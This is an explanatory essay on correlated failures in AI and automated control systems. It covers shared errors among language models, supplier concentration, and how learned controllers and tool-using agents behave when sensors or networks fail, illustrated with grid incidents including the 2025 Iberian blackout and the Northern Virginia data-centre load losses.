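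Another experiment by Kim and colleagues more closely resembles the case of the ten controllers. They had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak applicants whom any sensible employer would turn down, so not all of the agreement is error.

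All of this evidence comes from language models from 2024 or earlier, answering exam questions and reading résumés. The models that dose chlorine or time traffic signals are mostly smaller, and their developers often train them on local data, which should make them less alike. But several waterworks may buy from the same vendor, and each probably has few records of days when its network failed. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such days could be hard inputs for every controller in the city. A fair test would feed recordings of the same faults to controllers from several vendors and count how often they fail together.

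Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that an error shared by a group of AI agents looks to the operator just like a well-checked answer. It recommends different kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. For a chlorine doser, a fixed upper limit on the dose would be a better safeguard than a check by a similar model.

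### Sharing a supplier and erring alike

Correlated failure matters to insurers because they can cover many customers cheaply only if the customers don't all claim at once. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which separates two ways AI losses can spread. Cueto (2026) explains them in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. "Concentration" means that many organisations rely on a common provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. "Correlation" means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even if no supplier has an outage. This sense of correlation is narrower than the statistical definition of correlated failure, which covers both.

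Outages and shared errors are easy to confuse when a company has several AI suppliers. A second supplier protects against an outage at the first, unless both rent the same cloud or underlying model. It does not protect against errors that both suppliers' models make. These errors may also go unnoticed for longer, because the systems keep running. A hosted model that goes offline triggers an alarm within minutes, while two models that both misjudge muddy water may keep adding the wrong dose of treatment chemicals until somebody tests the water.

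The report also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. A controller could move between zones without any change to its software if many other controllers come to rely on the same supporting system.

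The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. The interviews identify exposures but do not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so they cannot be used to work out a value of β. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) also stresses this lack of measurement. The report does propose insurers' behavior as an indirect signal, since they may start to raise premiums, lower coverage limits or add exclusions when they think a risk is becoming unmanageable. That had not happened on a large scale by August 2026. Insurers were then mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

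### The case for concentration

Sharing a supplier may still be the right choice. Suppose each of the ten operators can run its model on its own server, which is down 1% of the time, or rent it from the same large company, whose service is down 0.1% of the time. With separate servers, the controllers are down for a combined 876 hours a year, almost never all at once. With the shared service, they are down for a combined 88 hours, but all ten are down during the same nine hours or so.

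Whether the shared service is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of controllers down. If ten failures do ten times as much harm as one, the shared service is ten times better. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that two failures do four times as much harm as one, the two options are almost equal. If it grows with the cube, the shared service is about eight times worse. The number of controllers also matters, because with 100 controllers and harm that grows with the square, an equally reliable shared service is about five times worse.

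Harm probably grows faster than the number of failures, at least in a city. A plant with a broken controller can borrow an engineer from another plant, but not when every plant needs its own engineers. Police officers can direct traffic at a few junctions but not at all of them. For unrelated office tasks, however, ten failures may be only ten times as bad as one, and a shared service would usually be the better choice.

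Accuracy can also matter more than diversity. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers hired the best people when each used one of five recent models from five different companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. But among the AI options, employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

The operators will tend to choose the shared service anyway. Each compares 88 hours of downtime with nine, and none bears the extra harm of being down at the same time as the others. Much the same happens in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring market, where an algorithm that is better for each employer can leave them all worse off when they all use it.

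A city could keep most of the benefit by splitting its controllers between two large suppliers, each down for 0.1% of the time. Total downtime would stay the same, but no more than five controllers would normally fail at once. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, total harm would be about half what it would be with one supplier. This estimate assumes the two suppliers don't share a data centre or power line, and it covers only outages, since both suppliers' models could still make the same mistake.

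## Why a controller tuned for steady conditions fails when its support goes

Splitting ten controllers evenly between two suppliers limits how many fail together, but if one supplier fails, five controllers still lose their support at once. That would do little harm if each had a good fallback. However, competent engineers often build controllers without one, partly because of how they select a learned rule and partly because of what a backup costs the owner.

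### What training leaves open

A policy is a rule that turns readings into actions. Let x stand for the readings, π(x) for the action that policy π takes, and ℓ for the resulting loss, such as minutes of traffic delay. Developers usually look for the policy with the lowest average loss over their data. If the support worked the whole time, they are minimising

L_up(π) = average of ℓ(x, π(x)) over readings gathered while the support worked

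Suppose the controller receives zeros from every pipe sensor only when the network is down, so those readings never enter the average. Two policies that agree on all other readings then get the same score, even if one holds the chlorine dose steady when it receives zeros and the other opens the valve fully. Which one is chosen depends on incidental factors, such as the type of model and the random numbers that training started from. The chosen policy may still respond sensibly to the zeros, but it was not selected for doing so.

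Including a few outages in the data helps less than one might expect. If the support is down for a share p of the time, the average becomes

L(π) = (1 − p) L_up(π) + p L_down(π)

Suppose an outage happens on one day in 2,000. Policy A loses 1 on an ordinary day and 2 on an outage day, while policy B loses 0.95 and 100. Their average daily losses are 1.0005 and 0.9995. B's average is lower because its 5% smaller loss on ordinary days outweighs its fifty times larger loss in an outage.

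The damage can also grow during the outage, because each action the controller takes changes the conditions it must respond to next. A traffic signal that gives too little green time to one approach to a junction creates a queue longer than any in its training data, and it then has to choose its next action under conditions that data didn't cover.

### What reaches the controller

When a network fails, some readings go missing, and software usually has to replace them, often with a zero or the last known value. Zeros are dangerous in traffic control because a lane with a dead detector then looks exactly like an empty lane, and an empty lane doesn't need a green light. The last known value is less alarming but, like the waterworks' frozen reading, can become just as wrong.

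Late readings cause a different problem, because the controller responds to a situation that has passed. Commands can also arrive late or get lost. Suppose the waterworks' software can still read the chlorine level but can't reach the pump. Because the level is too low, the software raises the requested dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre every five minutes. After an hour without any response, the request is 1.2 milligrams per litre too high, and the pump may carry it out in full when the link returns. Control engineers call this windup, and it also affects ordinary automatic controllers. The standard fix is to stop raising the request when the equipment isn't following it, but this works only if the software can detect that.

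Other people and machines also change their behaviour in an outage. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports on a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Some automated systems compensated for the misbehaviour of others and so put the aircraft into unusual states that were harder for the crew to recover from. Hidden couplings could also turn a designed backup into a single point of failure. Woods connects such cases with a 1950 warning about literal-minded machines by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. Such a machine takes actions that are right for the world in its model, but it cannot detect that it is operating in a different one.

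### A forest planted for the expected fires

A model from physics suggests that this kind of fragility may come from good design as well as from neglect. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest as a square grid, with 32 cells on each side in their examples. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards.

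If trees are scattered at random, the yield peaks when about 59% of the cells are full. Beyond that density, most trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always in the cell that most improved the expected yield, and reached yields above 90%. Their forest was dense but divided by firebreaks, with smaller blocks where sparks were more common.

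In a smaller example of the trade-off, a forest has two halves of 1,000 hectares each, and 99% of sparks land in the western half. The forester can build nine firebreaks, which divide each half into equal blocks.

| | All nine firebreaks in the west | Five in the west, four in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Average area burnt per spark, sparks as expected | 109 hectares | 167 hectares |
| Average area burnt per spark, sparks equally likely in both halves | 550 hectares | 183 hectares |

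Putting every firebreak in the west is the best plan for the expected sparks, but it is three times worse than the even plan if the sparks move. In Carlson and Doyle's model, a forest optimised for one pattern of sparks and then exposed to an even scatter has more large fires than small ones. The design is also very sensitive to flaws, since one tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through. Carlson and Doyle named this combination highly optimised tolerance, meaning that a system copes very well with the disturbances its designers planned for and badly with others. Even under the expected sparks, fire sizes follow a power law, so very large fires are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* derives the power law exactly for a continuous version of the forest.

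Carlson and Doyle insist that the model isn't a realistic picture of any specific system, though they see the same features in power grids and computer networks. For AI controllers, the analogy is closest where a scarce resource has to be divided up. A waterworks that cuts its stock of treated water because its AI predicts demand so well is doing the equivalent of moving a firebreak in the model. The remedy they mention, backing off a little from the peak yield, would mean keeping more treated water than the forecast requires. The policy that had never been given a row of zeros is a different case. Handling the zeros properly might not have made it any worse on ordinary days, but it was never trained to do so.

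### Why an owner may reasonably do without a backup

Suppose a backup link costs a controller's owner $1 a day. The network fails once in 2,000 days, and each failure costs the owner $1,000. The expected loss is $1,000 / 2,000, or $0.50 a day, so the owner is right not to buy the backup.

Now suppose ten such controllers share the network, and the harm comes to 5,000 per controller when they all fail together, because the owners and everyone around them get in each other's way. The expected harm is 2.5 a day per controller, so a backup that costs 1 is well worth having. But each owner still loses only 1,000, while other people bear the remaining 4,000, so a backup still saves the owner only 0.5 a day.

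The city may not need all ten backups. Suppose each owner loses 1,000 as before, and the harm to others is 400 times the square of the number of controllers that fail, which gives the same total for ten. The first backup then prevents an expected 4.3 a day of harm, and the ninth prevents 1.1. The tenth would prevent only 0.7, less than it costs, because a single failed controller causes little trouble. Owners considering only their own losses would not buy even the first. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) studies the forest in this form, with self-interested owners deciding separately.

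A regulator or an insurer could require backups or charge operators who don't have them. Either would need to know which controllers share the network.

### Experiments with failed sensors and wrong models

Tests of learned controllers often omit data loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11% to 31% less delay than a well-tuned conventional system, and a model trained on several traffic patterns kept its advantage under very different ones. It leaves sensor failures to future work. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) also leaves delayed and corrupted power grid measurements to future work.

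In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-signal controllers in one simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They then ran the controllers in a second simulator that stood in for the real street, on ten road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. In one set of tests, each lane's detector had a fixed chance of being broken for the whole run. For comparison, they ran a fixed timetable, which needs no detectors.

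| Chance that each detector is broken | Average trip, Bullhead 1 (fixed timetable: 183 s) | Average trip, Tempe 1×1 (fixed timetable: 198 s) | Networks where the learned controller beat the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 s | 143 s | 10 of 10 |
| 5% | 168 s | 154 s | 9 of 10 |
| 20% | 168 s | 154 s | 7 of 10 |
| 50% | 2,499 s | 155 s | 4 of 10 |
| 70% | 2,499 s | 370 s | 1 of 10 |

Bullhead 1 and Tempe 1×1 are both single junctions. At Bullhead 1, the average trip rose from two minutes to more than forty once half the detectors were likely to be broken, and only 53 vehicles got through, compared with 1,348 at the 5% setting. The same level of failure made almost no difference at Tempe 1×1. These figures come from single runs, so the results probably depended a good deal on which detectors broke. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if training leaves to chance how a controller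 behaves when many detectors are broken.

Controllers that don't use learning can also fail. Al Rafi and colleagues tested max-pressure, a hand-written rule that favours the movements with the most traffic waiting. At Bullhead 1, its average trip time rose from 146 to 972 seconds at the 50% setting, and on a network of three junctions in Cologne it rose from 69 to 1,257 seconds at only 5%. The timetable kept working because it used no sensors.

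Of all the changes they made, slow commands did the most damage. Sensor failure was milder in the typical case, despite Bullhead 1.

Results from power grids are more encouraging, though the faults were milder. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, trained a controller to reduce generation or demand when a neighbourhood grid is overloaded or its voltage leaves the permitted range. It could observe and control only 10% of the connection points, yet it cut the total size of the violations by 98.9%. With realistic measurement noise, the reduction was 98.8%. When they trained it on a grid model whose cable properties were typically off by about 5%, the reduction fell to 79.6%, and the number of cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301. The first stage, which decides whether there is anything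 to fix, missed 9.2% of violations instead of 0.3%. Hoppe and colleagues didn't test communication delays.

One study did include partial loss of communication. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) reports only a minor decline when some of the agents running a small grid's batteries failed, because the others could adapt using local information. A controller that needs little outside information is less affected when communication fails. But the study covers partial failures, and the failure of a shared network can cut every agent's link at once.

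### Experiments with language models and broken tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, such as a database or a weather service. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a fault injector between agents and their tools. To decide which faults to inject, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects. Most of the reported failures were explicit errors, and most persisted until somebody fixed the tool.

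The experiment ran every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. With the faults switched on, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But the agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have noticed little.

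Some of that fall was unavoidable. If a tool that supplies live data is down, no agent can supply the data, and even one that reported the problem might score badly. Scores fell by 97% on one task that used live game statistics, but by only 19% on a unit-conversion task. The low scores show how much of the agents' usefulness came from the tools, but they don't prove that the agents behaved badly.

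Wrong answers from a tool seem more dangerous than explicit errors. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents against 12 types of fault. The best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest 77, and most failures occurred when an agent confidently used a bad result. *When Tools Fail* (2026) found that recovery rates were 37% lower when a tool returned a plausible but wrong result than when it returned an error. Performance also fell noticeably in *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) when one tool call in ten was rejected at random.

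These agents mostly did office-style tasks. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) comes closer to physical control. It tested five language models on restoring electricity to customers after a simulated fault on a local power line, in 800 cases with reports of varying quality. It scored each attempt by its regret, which is 0 if the model did as well as the best plan found and 1 if it did no better than doing nothing. Average regret ran from 0.060 to 0.102 with complete and accurate reports, and from 0.089 to 0.172 with sparse and error-prone ones. Two simple non-AI methods did better with the sparse and error-prone reports, scoring 0.054 and 0.060. Every language model matched the best plan in at least half of its attempts, but in its worst 5% each did little or no better than doing nothing.

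### Which remedies hold up

The obvious remedy is to train controllers on faults as well as normal conditions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes 2019 work in which Rodrigues and Azevedo used this kind of training to make a single junction more resilient to sensor failures. Al Rafi and colleagues tried it more widely, including a random mixture of noise, dead detectors and short detection range in every training run. The retrained controllers often did much better when tested on such mixtures. At Bullhead 1, one mixture added 1,198 seconds to the average trip under the original controller and only 45 seconds under the retrained one. But when only the detectors failed, the retrained controllers did worse than the originals in 27 of 40 comparisons. They did worse at most of the mild failure levels, even though these were within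 the range of their training. Training with faulty sensors may have made the controllers rely less on sensor data in general, so that they made poor use of the detectors that still worked.

Methods that work out what has changed were generally more successful. For slow commands, the best methods predicted the traffic at the time the command would take effect. They removed most of the harm even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real one was as long as 60. Training under the delay without prediction removed much less. For bad sensors, a method can estimate the missing readings and pass them to an unchanged controller. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cut average travel time by 12.75% this way when sensors were lost. It needs a separate detector to identify the failure, and it estimates missing readings from those that remain, so it has no current data to use if an outage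 disables every sensor.

A second source of data helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) combines roadside detectors with reports from connected vehicles, and its controller suffers much less from missed detections than one that uses detectors alone. But if both sources send their data over the same mobile network, the controller loses both when that network fails.

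Another approach is robust control, in which engineers list possible disturbances and design a controller that stays within limits for all of them, even if it does slightly worse on an average day. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) applies a similar idea to learned controllers with different amounts of communication. Performance improved steadily as communication increased, and the controllers tolerated measurement errors of 1%, the largest that power systems allow. This approach is probably the best answer to a lost network, because it treats having few links as a normal condition. It can't cover disturbances that nobody listed, and the forest model applies again to those.

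Detecting unfamiliar inputs could help with those. A timer can easily detect a dead link by checking the age of the latest reading. Frozen or slowly drifting values are harder to detect because each one looks normal. *GridAnchor* (2026) tests a detector of bad inputs to grid controllers, scored so that 1 is perfect. Leaving one type of fault out of the training barely affected the detector's score on that type in six cases out of eight. The exceptions were drifts and replays of old data, where the scores dropped from 0.902 to 0.237 and from 0.174 to 0.043. At the 5% false alarm rate set in those tests, a check that ran every five minutes would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and staff might soon stop responding.

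### Whether general models improvise better

A chlorine doser has only a few years of data to draw on, whereas a large language model is trained on text about floods, power cuts and chemistry. The language model might therefore recognise an outage and work around it. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent did every unit conversion from memory instead of using the tool, and the grader gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. But answers without tools were about as common when the tools worked, so this was more a habit than a response to the fault. The agent also succeeded because unit conversions never change, but a model cannot learn from its training text how muddy a river is at the moment.

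The evidence on whether larger models cope better is mixed. Iannillo and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) kept no larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion, although their data can't rule out a modest difference. *When Tools Fail* found that larger models do cope better, but that this ability improves with size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's test, a model with 7 billion parameters beat ones with 14 and 24 billion. Neither they nor Iannillo and colleagues tested models near the frontier of late 2026, which may well improvise better. A controller that uses a large hosted model also needs the network to reach it, so the network failure that forces the controller to improvise may cut it off from the model.

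The error handling that engineers build around a model may matter as much as the model. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, one of the three frameworks lost less of its score than the other two, but the evidence for a real difference is weak, and its agents met far fewer faults than those of one of the others. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary put a fixed safety check between the language models and the switches of a simulated grid. It blocked 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The check used the true state of the simulated grid, but a check on a real grid would need its own measurements that keep working during the outage.

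### Fallbacks for one and fallbacks for all

Engineers usually judge a fallback by whether it is safe for the individual machine. A driverless taxi that stops when it loses its connection passes that test, but fleets that stopped together have blocked streets. Safety for one machine is not enough if the fallback uses something that others need at the same moment or makes their conditions worse.

Calling a person is a common example. Suppose the ten controllers from the earlier calculation, each down 1% of the time, all rely on two engineers who can each look after one controller. If the failures are independent, more than two controllers are down for only about an hour a year, so two engineers seem to be enough. If a tenth of the downtime is shared, there are too few engineers for more than nine hours a year, and eight controllers are waiting for most of that time. Diesel generators have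 a similar weakness when every site needs the same few fuel tankers.

Other fallbacks work as well for a thousand units as for one. A waterworks that holds its last safe dose for an hour takes nothing from its neighbours and doesn't affect their water. A fixed traffic timetable can even work better when every signal follows it, because engineers can plan the junctions together. On Al Rafi and colleagues' network of 16 signals in Tempe, trips averaged 133 seconds under the timetable, compared with 421 seconds under the learned controllers at the highest rate of detector failure. The timetable does have to suit the time of day, and the invented city's did not.

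To distinguish these cases, a test has to disconnect every unit in the same simulated city and include the drivers, repair crews and fuel deliveries that all the units would depend on. Unplugging one controller's cable isn't enough. Even Al Rafi and colleagues made each detector fail independently, so some usually kept working.

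## How devices that react alike turn a disturbance into a collapse

A controller can also do harm while working as designed, if enough others react the same way at the same time. For example, a solar farm disconnects from the grid to protect its equipment when the voltage gets too high. But if the farm was helping to hold the voltage down, disconnecting it raises the voltage for every farm nearby. If their limits are close to the first farm's, some of them disconnect too, which raises the voltage again. Engineers call each automatic disconnection a trip, and this sequence is a cascade because each trip makes the next more likely.

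### When a disturbance runs away

A short equation shows when such a loop stops and when it doesn't. Let x₀ be the voltage that the original disturbance would cause by itself, and let k be the further rise if every device tripped. F(x) is the share of devices whose limit is at or below the voltage x. The voltage settles where

x = x₀ + kF(x)

Now suppose a small extra push raises x₀ by δ. It trips an extra share F′δ of the devices, where F′ is the slope of F, or the share that trips per extra kilovolt. Those trips add kF′δ to the voltage, which causes more trips, and so on. The total rise is

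δ(1 + kF′ + (kF′)² + …) = δ / (1 − kF′)

as long as kF′ is less than 1. If it is more than 1, each round is bigger than the one before. The process then runs away until it reaches a range with few limits in it or has tripped every device.

Suppose k is 10 kilovolts (kV), the lowest limit is 435 kV, and a disturbance takes the voltage to 436 kV. The outcome depends on how widely the limits are spread.

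| | Limits spread evenly from 435 to 455 kV | Limits spread evenly from 435 to 440 kV |
|---|---|---|
| k times the slope | 0.5 | 2 |
| Voltage at first, and share of devices past their limit | 436 kV, 5% | 436 kV, 20% |
| After the first trips | 436.5 kV, 7.5% | 438 kV, 60% |
| After the second trips | 436.75 kV, 8.75% | 442 kV, 100% |
| In the end | 437 kV, 10% | 446 kV, 100% |

With the 20 kV spread, a disturbance that first goes 1 kV past the lowest limit ends up only 2 kV past it after the trips, but with the 5 kV spread, the same disturbance trips every device.

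Staggering the limits works here because it moves most of them upwards. Spreading them around the same average might not help. If the limits ran from 427.5 to 447.5 kV, a push to 434 kV would end up tripping 65% of the devices, whereas it would trip none in the narrow group. Engineers can also reduce k, or keep the normal voltage further below the lowest limit. The model leaves out time, which matters because slow trips give other equipment time to bring the voltage back.

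The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar model in 1978, using a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, a second will join once one other person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the riot stops at one person. A survey of average willingness to riot would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

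### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by voltage that rose too high.

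Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little current. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect for that purpose.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Around noon it also oscillated, and the operators disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They then damped the oscillations using steps that the French and Spanish operators had agreed in advance, but these steps left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range when the trips began.

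| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

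The last of these times comes from the trade site Digital Substation, the others from ENTSO-E. The first loss happened after a generator's transformer tripped, which also stopped reactive power from being absorbed behind it. The three losses totaled 2,010 MW in twenty seconds, about 8% of the Spanish demand that the blackout cut off. Each was larger than the one before, as the model predicts when k times the slope is above 1. The figures aren't enough to calculate that product, though, because voltage differs from place to place and other changes were also raising it.

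Spain and Portugal's automatic defence disconnected customers when the frequency fell, but ENTSO-E concludes that it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but here it also reduced the load on the lines further and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Like the firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's forest, the defence was set up for a different kind of disturbance.

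The panel found no single root cause, but most of the causes it lists correspond to a part of the model. For example, the margin below the first limit was thin. Spain's rules allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kV. A voltage that was legal for the grid could therefore trip a power station.

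Many protection settings also differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. At least ten trips broke the applicable rules, according to Digital Substation. Some plants tripped without delay, or measured the voltage at a point away from their connection to the grid. If the voltage at that point is higher than on the grid, the plant trips at a grid voltage below its stated limit.

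The remaining plants' response determined how much each trip raised the voltage. Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output regardless of the voltage. When one of these plants cut its output quickly, the reactive power it absorbed fell just as quickly. ENTSO-E found that some of these cuts affected the voltage about as much as switching a piece of grid equipment. Some conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control the voltage, didn't absorb as much reactive power as they should have. The rules required them to match a target 75% of the time, but didn't specify how they should respond to sudden changes and set no financial penalty for missing the target.

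Shunt reactors could have absorbed the surplus, but people had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and twenty seconds was too short to connect the rest. Small solar systems, including those on houses, were also tripping. Local grid operators could not monitor these systems in real time, and the panel's evidence on when they tripped comes from one inverter company.

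Blame for the blackout is still disputed. The panel's report divides responsibility among the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, the power stations and the rules, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica (2025) had called for a review of the overvoltage settings on the lines and transformers that connect power stations to the grid. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* records that the operator denied any wrongdoing after the panel's report came out.

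### Germany's 50.2 Hz limit

German engineers found a shared limit of this kind before it caused a blackout. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency rises when generation exceeds demand. An old rule required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, which hardly mattered while there was little solar power. By 2011 the rule applied to about 315,000 larger solar systems with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts (GW), according to the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German body that sets technical rules for power networks.

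Unlike the Spanish trips, these would at first have moved the frequency back toward normal, since the grid had too much generation. But Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, so losing 9 GW on a sunny day could have turned a small surplus into a large shortage.

A second group of German generators would have made such a shortage worse. They had a combined capacity of 27 GW and were set to disconnect when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* by the German economy ministry (BMWi). The ministry warned of a possible complete power failure and planned to make the operators of about 21,000 plants change the plants' settings.

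FNN proposed that about a third of the solar capacity should reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. The rest would still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies depending on the type of inverter, the device that turns a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. Staggering the shutoffs only works if the devices differ, whereas a gradual response is smooth even if they are all the same. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency in some cases.

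FNN put the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Few systems could be adjusted remotely, so technicians would have to visit most of them, converting at least 8,500 a month for about three years. The government made the changes compulsory in 2012. When 200,000 systems had been converted, pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was late because it involved so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. A later count in NS Energy put the number needing conversion at about 400,000.

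### The Blue Cut fire

Devices can also react alike to something that isn't happening. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines in Southern California. Protective equipment cleared every one normally, and none of them cut off a solar plant. Even so, the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation at 11:45 a.m., according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid.

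About 700 MW of the loss came from a measurement error. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, so some inverters calculated that the frequency had fallen to 57 Hz or below and tripped within ten milliseconds. The real frequency, normally 60 Hz, never fell below 59.867 Hz. About 450 MW more was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had dropped too low, and their output took about two minutes to return.

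Each inverter that misread the frequency would have tripped even if the others hadn't, so this was a common-cause failure. Part of the common cause was a NERC standard that listed an instantaneous trip for frequencies of 57 Hz or less, which many manufacturers read as a requirement. NERC recommended clarifying that the standard allowed a trip at that level but didn't require one, and the manufacturers proposed adding a short delay before tripping.

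The local utility and the grid operator then searched their records and found eleven losses of this type in less than nine months. Changing the settings didn't end the wider problem. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, lists four disturbances in 2024 in which faults led to large losses of solar and other generation. In one, 28 plants or units dropped 1,046 MW, though the technical causes may have differed from those of 2016.

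### Data centres in Northern Virginia

Data centres contain thousands of devices that switch to batteries or diesel generators when they detect abnormal grid voltage. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia left the grid in this way. Data Center Dynamics reported that 60 data centres were involved.

NERC's *Incident Review* traced most of the loss to two sensible rules that nobody had checked against each other. After a lightning arrester failed on a power line, the line's equipment automatically tried to reconnect it three times at each end, as designed, in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the customers' voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Many of the data centres counted dips, and three within a minute would typically move a data centre to backup power until somebody switched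 it back by hand.

The third dip came sixteen seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand immediately left the grid and stayed off for hours. The counters all had the same limit of three dips, so they acted together. The loss of demand raised the local voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors, which raise voltage.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another line in Virginia and nearly 3,900 MW of load moved to backup power, the most that the regional grid operator, PJM, had ever seen (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Dominion, the local utility, recorded a loss of 2,970 MW and another of 1,099 MW about a minute later.

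PJM says the second loss happened because the first had pushed the voltage too high, the same loop as in Spain. Dominion's preliminary finding is that load disconnected during the line's attempts to reconnect, the last of which came ten seconds before the second loss. Both may have contributed. The second loss was 37% of the first, which, if PJM is right, would fit a disturbance that grows and then stops. Automatic equipment and operators were also disconnecting capacitors, and the customers were back on the grid within half an hour.

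In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, says data centres tripped together because companies had repeated the same reference design from campus to campus: "correlated design produced correlated tripping". Each building had protected itself and kept computing, so the owners' records showed nothing wrong. Savalia argues that the industry should help write the new rules before regulators write them alone, an argument that also serves the industry's interests.

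Those rules mostly concern ride-through, which requires a device to stay connected during disturbances up to a given size and length. In the model, this keeps F flat across ordinary disturbances. Texas approved ride-through rules for data centres that took effect in August 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). In July the federal energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to file standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. The standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

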